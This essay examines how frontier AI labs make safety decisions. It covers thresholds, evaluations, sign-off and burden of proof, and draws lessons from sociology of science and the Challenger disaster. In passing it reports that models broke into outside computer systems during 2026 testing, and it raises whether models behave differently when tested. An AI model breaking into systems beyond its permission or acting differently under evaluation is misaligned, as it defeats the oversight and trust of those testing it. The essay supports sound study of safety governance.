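# How researchers' attitudes and laboratory culture shape AI safety decisions

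## Where personal judgement enters a safety decision

A safety decision is a choice to train, test, restrict, release, delay or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system because of the harm it might do. Companies that develop AI regularly have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or sell. The most important of these decisions fall to frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The people who make them have incomplete evidence and work largely under rules that their own company wrote. Anthropic (2026) describes its rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary framework.

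Money, competition and the technical facts clearly affect safety decisions, but it is less clear how much those decisions also depend on how researchers feel about danger, what they have said in public and what their colleagues regard as normal. Scholars asked this question about physicists and nuclear engineers long before anyone asked it about AI companies. It became pressing in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during testing, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

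### One model, from threshold to sign-off

Most frontier laboratories publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of the actions in these policies as if-then commitments, under which a company must strengthen its protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability. Applying these commitments takes judgement, although they look nearly automatic on paper. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the steps involved. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, but the sequence it describes is still a good guide to where people have to use their judgement.

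In a hypothetical case, a laboratory working under OpenAI's rules has trained a new model, and some of its staff suspect the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

People set the thresholds for a safety decision long before anyone makes it. OpenAI tracks only capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. No experiment can settle how much help is meaningful. The definition of severe harm also means that reviewers don't consider some dangers at all. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, for example, because it did not fit the criteria. Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's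 *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may revise a threshold because the old one measured the wrong thing or because it had become inconvenient, and outsiders can't tell which from the revision alone.

OpenAI then runs automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. It can add "deep dives", such as probing by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. All of these tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, since nobody can let an amateur try to build the weapon. The testers choose the stand-ins and decide how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so the testers have to guess how much more it can do.

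Suppose the invented model answers laboratory questions expertly but plans whole projects badly. Its scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. Under the framework, the group reaches that finding through "holistic judgment".

Real test results are just as mixed. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 13 of 16 participants in one biology exercise thought the task would be impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no submission had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. These figures come from the model's system card, the report on safety tests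 that a laboratory publishes with a model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

People can still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been met. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on whether AI is doubling the pace of the company's own progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks on internal data, interviews and informal staff polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the team estimated that the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence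 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other laboratories.

Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88, and 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more. The company maintained that the model had not crossed the threshold, and thezvi called that conclusion motivated. The day after the release, in a filing for its stock-market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. The policy applies where the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" the acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models.

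METR's staff saw a private version of the August risk report and much unpublished data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. They reported that much of the material had "multiple plausible interpretations". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly conceded that although AI speeds up the company's research, it is hard to say exactly how much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot work through the argument themselves.

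Suppose the panel finds that the invented model has crossed the threshold, and the product team proposes three safeguards: training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, and restricting access. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so someone must judge how much remaining doubt "sufficiently" allows. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found no stated level of assurance in the sections on safeguards and concluded that the document was not much of a commitment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has since taken up safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic grades many of its claims in words. In its August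 report, it rates one danger "very unlikely" and a supporting claim "somewhat unlikely", and two careful readers could turn the second phrase into very different percentages.

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

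OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, though the board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and may decide without them. At other companies, lines of authority can be less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company at 75 per cent for its go/no-go procedure but still asked for more detail on who decides and when. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve the risk report when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk the company adds to what others already create.

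Decision-makers usually have options between approving and refusing a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes gradual release and gated or hosted access among them. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Leaders can also choose to delay when no test result requires it. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the move precautionary and denied that any incident or well-founded concern had prompted it.

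### Probability, values and the burden of proof

Some invented numbers help to separate the kinds of disagreement that can arise at the last step. Let the harm from the biological misuse of the model be 40 units and the cost of delay, in lost revenue and lost benefit to users, be 1 unit. Assume that delay would avoid the harm entirely. Release is then worthwhile only if

probability × harm < cost of delay.

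The dividing line is 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 per cent. Three reviewers have read the same file:

| Reviewer | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cost put on delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 0.8 | 1 | Release |
| Ben | 3% | 1.2 | 1 | Delay |
| Chloe | 2% | 0.8 | 0.5 | Delay |

Ana and Ben differ in risk judgement, a person's estimate of how likely and how bad a harm is. More testing might bring their estimates closer. Ana and Chloe have the same risk judgement but different values. Chloe thinks the world loses less by waiting, so she draws her line at 1.25 per cent. A reassuring test could bring her estimate below that line, but no test of the model will change where she draws it. Someone who saw only the votes would group Ben and Chloe together.

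Reviewers who agree on everything else can still disagree about release if they place the burden of proof differently. Suppose all three agree on a best estimate of 2 per cent for the risk, a plausible range of 1 to 4 per cent, and a loss from delay of 1. If the company's rule is to release unless somebody shows that the risk exceeds 2.5 per cent, it releases the model. If the rule is to wait until somebody shows that the risk is below 2.5 per cent, it holds the model back. An expected-value calculation using the best estimate favours release in both cases, so the second rule reflects a further choice about which mistake the company would rather make.

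Companies have made that choice both ways. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards before making a final finding, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic could not rule out a doubling with Mythos 5.2, but did not treat that uncertainty as meeting the threshold. The hazards and rules differed, so the contrast does not show which company is more careful. OpenAI's leaders later proposed requiring every developer to prove its safeguards adequate before a model passes a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

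If delay would remove only half the risk, perhaps because a rival is about to release something similar, the line rises to 5 per cent and Ben votes for release as well. Beliefs about competitors can therefore change a decision even when nobody thinks the model is safer. A shift of half a percentage point would make Ana indifferent, whereas a reviewer who starts at 20 per cent would have to cut the estimate to an eighth to reach the line. Personal leanings of ordinary strength should therefore matter most in close cases, such as 1.88 against a threshold of 2.

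### Attitude, ego and culture

An attitude is a settled favourable or unfavourable view of something, including the feelings attached to it. Ben may have distrusted quick releases for years before he opened this file. Emotional stance is narrower and means someone's habitual feeling about a risk, such as dread, excitement, calm or resignation. Ego is the wish to protect one's status, life's work or image of oneself as good and competent. An engineer who built the safeguards may feel some of these are at stake when a colleague calls the safeguards weak. Any of these influences could raise or lower the probability a reviewer writes down, change how heavily the reviewer weighs the harm of delay, or make one rule of proof seem like common sense.

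Organisational culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits from which members learn what is normal, what is rewarded and what can be said. Safety culture is the part that determines how much weight the organisation gives to danger relative to speed, cost and success. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel advising the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures nuclear plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". This definition describes a good safety culture, but the term is also used more loosely for something every organisation has, whether strong or weak.

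The nuclear group insisted that safety culture is "attitudinal as well as structural". Management supplies a framework, and staff respond to it. OpenAI's advisory panel is part of the structure, but attitudes also affect whether a junior tester dares to write "cannot rule out" in a report a week before launch. The group expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so it listed outward signs to check. ICSI (2017), an industrial-safety institute, cautions against explaining behaviour by individuals alone. Ben's dread, for example, may owe a lot to where he sits and whom he reports to.

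### Four explanations of the same decision

Suppose that Ben, a known worrier, votes to delay a model. Worry may have held the model back, but other explanations fit the same facts. People arguing about real laboratories constantly face this problem. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relates that when the critic Nathan Calvin questioned Anthropic's conduct, Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, and remarked that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

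If attitudes drive decisions, Ben would have voted differently had he felt differently, even with the same pay, competition and test results. Experimenters can approximate this comparison by changing how people feel and keeping other conditions the same, but the stakes are rarely close to those of a decision about a frontier model.

Incentives might instead produce both the attitude and the decision. A reviewer whose savings are in company shares has a reason both to favour release and to feel calm about it, so the calm may have no separate effect on the decision. If so, a change in rewards should shift feelings and votes together. It is not always obvious which decision the rewards favour. HuffPost Greece reported that Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent when it announced its training delay, soon after its listing. Share prices move for many reasons, but caution can evidently be compatible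 with commercial success, so a delay is weak evidence that a company acted on principle.

Attitudes also affect safety decisions through selection, as laboratories hire and promote people with certain attitudes and lose others. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of advancing irresponsibly, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). When a worried person leaves, the remaining staff are calmer on average, although nobody has changed their mind. Leaders' choice of advisers can have the same effect, whether or not they intend it. A survey taken afterwards would find relaxed staff and permissive decisions, but it couldn't distinguish selection from persuasion. To do that, a researcher would have to follow the same people from before they joined until after they left.

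Another possible explanation is that everyone is responding to the technical evidence, and calm reviewers are calm because the tests found no problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (models acting against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. People who follow the evidence would make that kind of change, and they should also agree when they see the same data, whatever their temperament or employer. METR and Anthropic agreed on the size of the risk from automated research but disagreed on whether the July models might have crossed the threshold. Their disagreement counts against the strictest version of this explanation, but it does not establish any of the others, because METR's reviewers may differ from Anthropic's in attitude, incentives and how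 they came to the job, all at the same time.

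## Field studies of scientists: commitment, confidence and distance from the work

Sociologists and anthropologists have studied for decades how scientists form and defend their judgements, mostly in universities and government laboratories. Their classic studies predate the frontier AI laboratories. Each describes how attachment, confidence or fear might affect a decision about danger, but that effect depends on conditions that may not exist at a private AI company.

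### Merton's norms and the check on self-interest

The sociologist Robert Merton explained how science can work even if individual scientists are vain or biased. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he named four norms that scientists regard as binding. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism" makes findings common property, so researchers must publish them. Disinterestedness forbids them to bend their work to personal gain. Organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement and test beliefs against evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions treat as beyond question.

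Merton attributed scientists' disinterestedness to checks by other experts rather than to unusual honesty. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than anyone else, and he assumed that they have the usual mixture of motives, including the wish to beat a rival. A scientist who bends the evidence risks exposure, so honesty serves self-interest as well as conscience. Merton compared this scrutiny to "rigorous policing" and credited it with the near-absence of fraud in science. But he gave no count of frauds, and he inferred the norms from scientists' customs, their writings and their indignation when somebody broke the rules. His essay is therefore better evidence of what scientists expect of each other than of how they behave.

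On this account, the temperament of a laboratory's staff matters less than whether qualified outsiders can check their work. A private company prevents much of that checking. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of the duty to share findings, and thought common ownership of knowledge was incompatible with treating technology as private property. He also warned that experts can abuse their authority when their peers lose control over them and the public can't tell good claims from bad ones. METR's access to Anthropic's unpublished data made some checking possible again, but other experts can't check METR's work. If Merton was right, ego should do the most harm in the parts of a safety argument that only employees can read.

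### The moon scientists and their favourite theories

Ian Mitroff compared Merton's picture with the behaviour of the scientists who studied the moon during the Apollo landings. His article *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) covers 42 of the most prestigious over three and a half years. (The American Institute of Physics' guide to his papers, *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists, 1969-1972* (2008), gives the number as 43.) He interviewed each scientist four times, between missions, to see whether their opinions changed as new data came back.

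In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, which NASA partly funded, Mitroff looked for stubbornness by asking the scientists who among them was most committed to a pet hypothesis and least likely to give it up because of the Apollo data. They kept naming the same three. The whole group then rated those three, two other colleagues and themselves on ten seven-point scales, such as biased to impartial and rigid to flexible. They saw the three as brilliant, creative and speculative, but also as aggressive, biased and rigid. The differences between the types of scientist were far too large to be due to chance. Over three years of missions, the group perceived almost no change in the three's positions on the hypotheses they were famous for.

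These ratings measure reputation, and colleagues may overlook small changes of mind in a scientist known for stubbornness. Envy may also have affected the ratings, since the three attracted more jealousy and hostility than anyone else in the study. Mitroff held his first interviews in November 1969, some months after the first rocks arrived, so he had none from before the evidence began to come in. The scientists' ratings of themselves also deserve some suspicion. Nearly all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer, yet on average they placed themselves moderately towards the impartial end of the scale.

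Mitroff also asked each scientist, at several points in the programme, how probable the rival hypotheses were. This measures belief more directly. An AI company could easily do the same by recording its reviewers' estimates before and after every round of testing, and it would soon see which reviewers never change theirs.

Many of the scientists told Mitroff that attachment to a theory is a good thing, and he largely agreed. One doubted that anyone without commitment would have the energy to fight the bureaucratic and physical obstacles to collecting data on the moon. Another thought that some sides of an argument would never get a hearing if nobody was biased in their favour. Scientists also had to attract notice. "The statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in," one said, because nobody really listens to neutral ones. But the scientists also knew that commitment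 has drawbacks. One said that no reputable scientist consciously falsifies evidence, but that scientists subconsciously give less priority to data that goes against them.

Mitroff concluded that conflict between partisan scientists can produce objectivity. Each scientist tries to confirm his own theory and refute his opponents', so between them they test both. He proposed that every norm on Merton's list has an opposing counter-norm. For example, scientists are expected to ignore who is making a claim, but they also habitually pay close attention to who is making it. Mitroff wrote that science would probably collapse if any one norm operated without restraint (quoted by Davis, 2007, on a mailing list about scientific publishing). He admitted that many of his subjects' reasons might be rationalisations and that his sample of about forty scientists was small. He generalised from them anyway,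 partly to provoke others to do similar studies.

His argument holds only if opponents can see the evidence and have time to use it. NASA sent lunar samples to competing teams, and the losing side could argue for as long as it liked. Planetary scientists did not converge on today's leading theory, that the moon formed after a giant impact, until the 1980s, but mistaken theories hurt nobody in the meantime. At an AI company, the people for and against a release have the same employer and often own the same shares, they may have only weeks to decide, and outside rivals can't examine the unpublished tests. Because nobody in that setting opposes the product as strongly as its team supports it, a company could recreate some of the conditions of lunar science by giving a determined sceptic the same data and standing as the product team.

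### The certainty trough

Mitroff's scientists all worked close to the evidence. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked how confidence changes as people get further away from it. His earlier history of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), centred on how anyone knew that a missile would land near its target. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie 1998) proposes a curve that plots uncertainty against distance from the work. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, falls to a trough among those who rely on it and are loyal to the programme, and is highest among people whom the programme has alienated or who favour a different technology. MacKenzie called it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it.

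People close to the technical work are less certain because they know how the figures were produced. A missile's accuracy figure rests on a limited number of test flights and on assumptions about how the missile would behave on an untested wartime route. The engineer who made the assumptions remembers them, but an officer may receive only the figure. An AI tester might likewise know that a reassuring score came from one way of prompting the model and that several tasks had technical faults, while the chief executive may be told only that the result was "below threshold". Accounts of the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986, describe a similar gap between engineers and managers.

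Opponents have their own reasons for doubt. The reading-group post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) cites Barry Goldwater, a supporter of bomber aircraft who attacked the accuracy of nuclear missiles in his 1964 presidential campaign. A student essay on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie as observing that people used the same uncertainty to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for larger warheads. A critic's doubt may therefore be well founded but strong for reasons other than the evidence.

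Applied to an AI company's claim that its tests show a model to be safe enough, the curve gives these predictions:

| Relation to the work | Missile guidance | AI counterpart | Predicted confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the evidence | Guidance engineers | Researchers who build and test the model | Moderate |
| Relies on the evidence and supports the programme | Officers and officials | Executives, product staff and satisfied users | Highest |
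| Distrusts the programme or prefers an alternative | Bomber supporters | Outside critics | Lowest |

Two people can be equally optimistic about a model but differ in how certain they are. Suppose a tester and an executive both put the chance of serious harm from a model at 2 per cent. The tester thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 4 per cent, while the executive, who has seen only the summary, thinks it is between 1.8 and 2.2. If the company releases a model unless somebody shows that the risk exceeds 2.5 per cent, both will approve. If it waits until somebody shows that the risk is below 2.5 per cent, the executive will approve and the tester won't. A certainty trough would therefore do the most damage in a company with the more cautious second rule, because the people who make the final decision would conclude too early that the rule had been met.

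AI fits MacKenzie's curve poorly in several respects. The curve depends on a clear line between the people who produce knowledge and the people who use it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers through interviews and participant observation, and had trouble drawing that line because climate models are built at many sites and the scientists who build one part often use others. She also found that modellers are sometimes worse than users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models, which contradicts the assumption that the makers are the best judges. AI researchers are in a similar position. They use their own models to write code and run experiments, and they train a model without designing its inner workings, so an outsider who spends months probing it may know some of its faults better than they do.

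Executives who have done research themselves are also a poor match for MacKenzie's loyal users. Amodei, for example, is a former researcher who postponed a training run as a precaution. The delay does not measure his confidence in any particular test, but it suggests that he had some doubts. Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic and criticised it, is difficult to place for a different reason, because he was both close to the work and alienated from it.

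Critics of AI also disagree with each other about what to doubt. Goldwater thought the missiles worked less well than their makers claimed. Some critics of AI companies think the same about AI models, while others fear that the models are more capable than tests show. Both groups distrust the companies, but they would make opposite predictions about how powerful the next model will be. The reading-group post makes a related complaint about the original diagram. Factors other than distance affected a person's view of missile accuracy, including his branch of the military and his theory of how to win the cold war.

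The trough is best treated as a hypothesis about one part of the process, the loss of doubts about a result as it passes from testers to people who want the programme to succeed. MacKenzie presented it as a schematic pattern that several pieces of research suggested, and he did not measure it in a sample. A test in an AI company would ask everyone one narrow question, such as how likely a particular evaluation is to have understated the model's ability, and compare their best guesses and the width of the ranges they give around them. According to his university profile, *Donald MacKenzie*, he is beginning research on the large general-purpose models that frontier laboratories build.

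### Fear and control at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson's fieldwork suggests that an institution can change what its members fear, which matters because fear might otherwise restrain people who build dangerous things. Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, introduced him as an anthropologist who had studied American nuclear weapons scientists since 1984. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) is about the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designed the neutron bomb and the warhead for the MX missile, according to the University of California Press.

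The scientists did not fear the weapons they created, according to MIT News. Three-quarters were active Christians, and an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Gusterson's explanation focuses on what happened to people after they arrived. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, he wrote that the laboratory turns newcomers into weapons scientists partly because it "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements".

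Secrecy was part of this training. Formal and informal rules kept the scientists from discussing their work with outsiders, including their spouses. The MIT Technology Review describes a woman who learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. The scientists also policed themselves, for instance by avoiding peace activists' meetings. As a result, a scientist with doubts could probably discuss the details only with people who had come to accept doing the same work.

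Nuclear tests then made the weapons scientists more confident. A test took enormous technical effort, and taking part in one marked a scientist's entry into the community. Each success supported their shared assumption that competent people can control nuclear weapons. Gusterson found that the scientists extended this sense of mastery to the political and military setting in which someone might use the bombs. The tests didn't justify that step, because a device exploding as its designers predicted doesn't show that a government will behave sensibly in a crisis. Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* adds that the laboratory's culture discouraged thought about the weapons' medical effects and encouraged scientists to identify with machines rather than bodies.

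Gusterson quotes Donald King, an administrator who resigned and joined the antinuclear movement. King had the impression that most employees, like him, had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and that most had never thought much about whether it was moral. This is hard to reconcile with the publisher's summary of the book, which describes many of the scientists as deeply convinced that their work was moral. King may have known different people, or changing sides may have altered his memory of them. Both accounts may also be right, if recruits who arrived without a view acquired one on the job. That reading supports Gusterson's emphasis on training rather than selection.

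Secrecy kept Gusterson out of the workplace, so he relied on interviews. Such interviews can show how people learned to talk and feel about danger, and can reveal a process that no questionnaire would have asked about, but they can't show what the same people would have believed had they worked elsewhere. The scientists also had a professional interest in the tests that gave them their confidence, so incentives and culture both favored testing. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* points out that Livermore's main product was nuclear tests, since other plants manufactured the weapons. When pressure to end testing grew in the 1980s, the laboratory argued for continuing.

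Staff at AI companies also work under confidentiality and go through intense shared efforts that end in a launch. After a run of launches without disaster, they could come to trust their control of the technology in much the same way, even if those launches are little guide to how strangers or governments will use the next model. But a nuclear test showed designers fairly clearly what they wanted to know, whereas most AI safety tests measure the danger only indirectly. AI staff have also had to deal with public failures, such as the models that broke into outside systems during testing in 2026.

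Frontier laboratories discuss catastrophe more openly than Livermore did. Anthropic, for instance, publishes its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Gusterson would probably not take this as proof that staff there can express fear freely. The publisher's summary of his book mentions "disciplined emotions", and a company could discipline fear by setting a format, a schedule and a calm vocabulary for expressing it, as well as by leaving it unspoken. To find out whether staff can express fear freely, an interviewer could ask them what happened to the last colleague who sounded frightened in a meeting. AI researchers can also leave more easily than weapons designers could, because several companies want their skills. Doubters who would have stayed and adapted at Livermore may leave an AI company, so selection may explain more of the calm there than it did at Livermore.

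### Different standards of evidence

Two groups can also disagree about a danger even when neither has an emotional stake in the answer. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used the term "epistemic culture" for the practices by which a research community decides what counts as knowledge and who is worth listening to. Her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares particle physicists at CERN with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in very large collaborations and spent much of their effort studying the errors and limits of their own detector, because they couldn't trust a signal until they knew how the machine might have produced it by itself. The biologists worked in small groups at the bench. When a procedure failed, they tended to vary it until it worked, without finding out exactly what had gone wrong.

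Each habit suits the field where it arose, because repeating an experiment costs little at a laboratory bench and a great deal at an accelerator. But the two habits could lead to different safety decisions. Suppose a company's new safeguard has blocked every attack that its testers tried. A reviewer with the biologists' habits might accept it because it works. A reviewer with the physicists' habits would want to know how many attacks the testers could have missed and whether the model had behaved differently because it was being tested. They could disagree even if neither was protecting a reputation or a shareholding.

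People who follow the evidence may still disagree about the same data if they require different amounts of proof for the same claim. This may be why METR and Anthropic disagreed about the July models. An observer who ignores that possibility will be too quick to attribute the disagreement to fear, loyalty or money.

Knorr Cetina watched physicists and biologists closely over years, so her comparison is strong evidence that respected sciences have different standards of proof. It covers only two fields, and it doesn't show how much those standards contribute to any particular decision. Both groups also belonged to established disciplines that trained their own new researchers. A frontier laboratory puts people from several disciplines on the same project, so it may contain more than one epistemic culture. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have since used the idea to describe the AI safety community.

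### Oppenheimer's personal authority

When an organisation has no settled standards, its members may rely on their trust in a particular person instead. Charles Thorpe and Steven Shapin examined the best-known scientific example in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (2000). Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. Thorpe and Shapin drew on the sociologist Max Weber's concept of charismatic authority, which exists because followers believe that a leader has exceptional personal qualities. Weber distinguished it from authority based on tradition or on rules and office. Many sociologists expected charisma to fade from large technical organisations as rules took over.

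Los Alamos was a large technical laboratory, but its rules were unsettled. Academic scientists used to open discussion had joined a military project that required secrecy, and they disagreed about what the laboratory should be like. Veterans remembered that Oppenheimer understood everyone's work and seemed to be present wherever something important happened. Thorpe and Shapin argued that his personal authority helped to hold the laboratory together because people could trust him even when they disagreed about the rules.

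Most of the testimony comes from after the war, when the project had succeeded and its director was famous. People tend to remember a leader more favourably after a success. The case is good evidence that charismatic authority can exist in a technical organisation and of how its members experienced it, but we can't tell how much difference the director made, because there is no comparison with Los Alamos under a less charismatic one.

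AI companies mainly resemble the weapons laboratories in the laboratories' early years. Gusterson (2005), writing about generations of weapons designers, described the early laboratories as smaller and much less formal than they later became, with younger staff, and he dated the great breakthroughs in design to that period. Frontier AI laboratories have grown quickly under publicly prominent founders, and they keep rewriting their rules for handling danger. When the safety framework doesn't make clear whether a model is acceptable, employees may reasonably consider whether the chief executive seems worried.

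The chain of command is different, however. Oppenheimer answered to an army general, Leslie Groves, and the decision to use the bomb belonged to the president. At OpenAI, where the chief executive normally has the final say, the person staff trust to judge the danger may also have the formal power to accept it. Advisers who admire such a leader might soften their recommendations before anyone overrules them, and the record would then show only agreement. A company could check for this by having its advisers write down their recommendations before and after they learn the leader's view.

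## Accident research: how organisations stop noticing danger

An organisation can come to accept a danger through a series of small decisions that each seem reasonable at the time, without any leader persuading it to. Investigators have documented this most thoroughly at NASA, which lost the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. NASA had capable engineers and formal safety reviews, and some of its staff had known for years about the faulty part that caused the accident.

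### A fault that NASA learned to live with

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, the second ring serving as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. On *Challenger*, gas escaped through a joint and destroyed the vehicle. The Presidential Commission on the accident (1986) traced the problem back nine years:

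| Date | Evidence of danger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A pressure test showed the joint opening when it should have closed | Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems |
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a primary ring on the second flight | NASA left the damage out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | Further tests showed that the backup ring might not seal | NASA reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
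| February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded on one flight | Thiokol calculated a maximum depth of erosion, and NASA accepted it |
| January 1985 | In the coldest launch so far, heat reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring never sealed, and gas eroded its backup | NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for every later flight |

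Some engineers objected early. Leon Ray of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote in 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two more warnings for his branch chief to sign, and the commission found no reply to either.

NASA had a technical argument each time it accepted the damage. In 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held its seal in the laboratory, which left a safety margin of 0.005 inches. A year later a ring lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, said that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, which this one hadn't, and that a leak check at higher pressure would catch such rings in future. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that the result should have cast doubt on the analysis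 of the other joints too.

The leak check also made the damage more common, because the air blew holes in a protective putty and hot gas passed through them. Inspectors had found damage in the joints between segments on one of the first nine flights. After NASA raised the test pressure, they found it on more than half of flights. Thiokol and NASA knew of the link but kept the higher pressure because it ensured that each joint passed its test.

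The shuttle's 24 safe returns before *Challenger*'s last launch were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every launch had a 2 per cent chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed 62 per cent of the time (0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62). Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict that managers would be more confident than engineers.

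### Who had to prove what

The evening before the launch, forecasters expected a launch temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that cold rubber would seal too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

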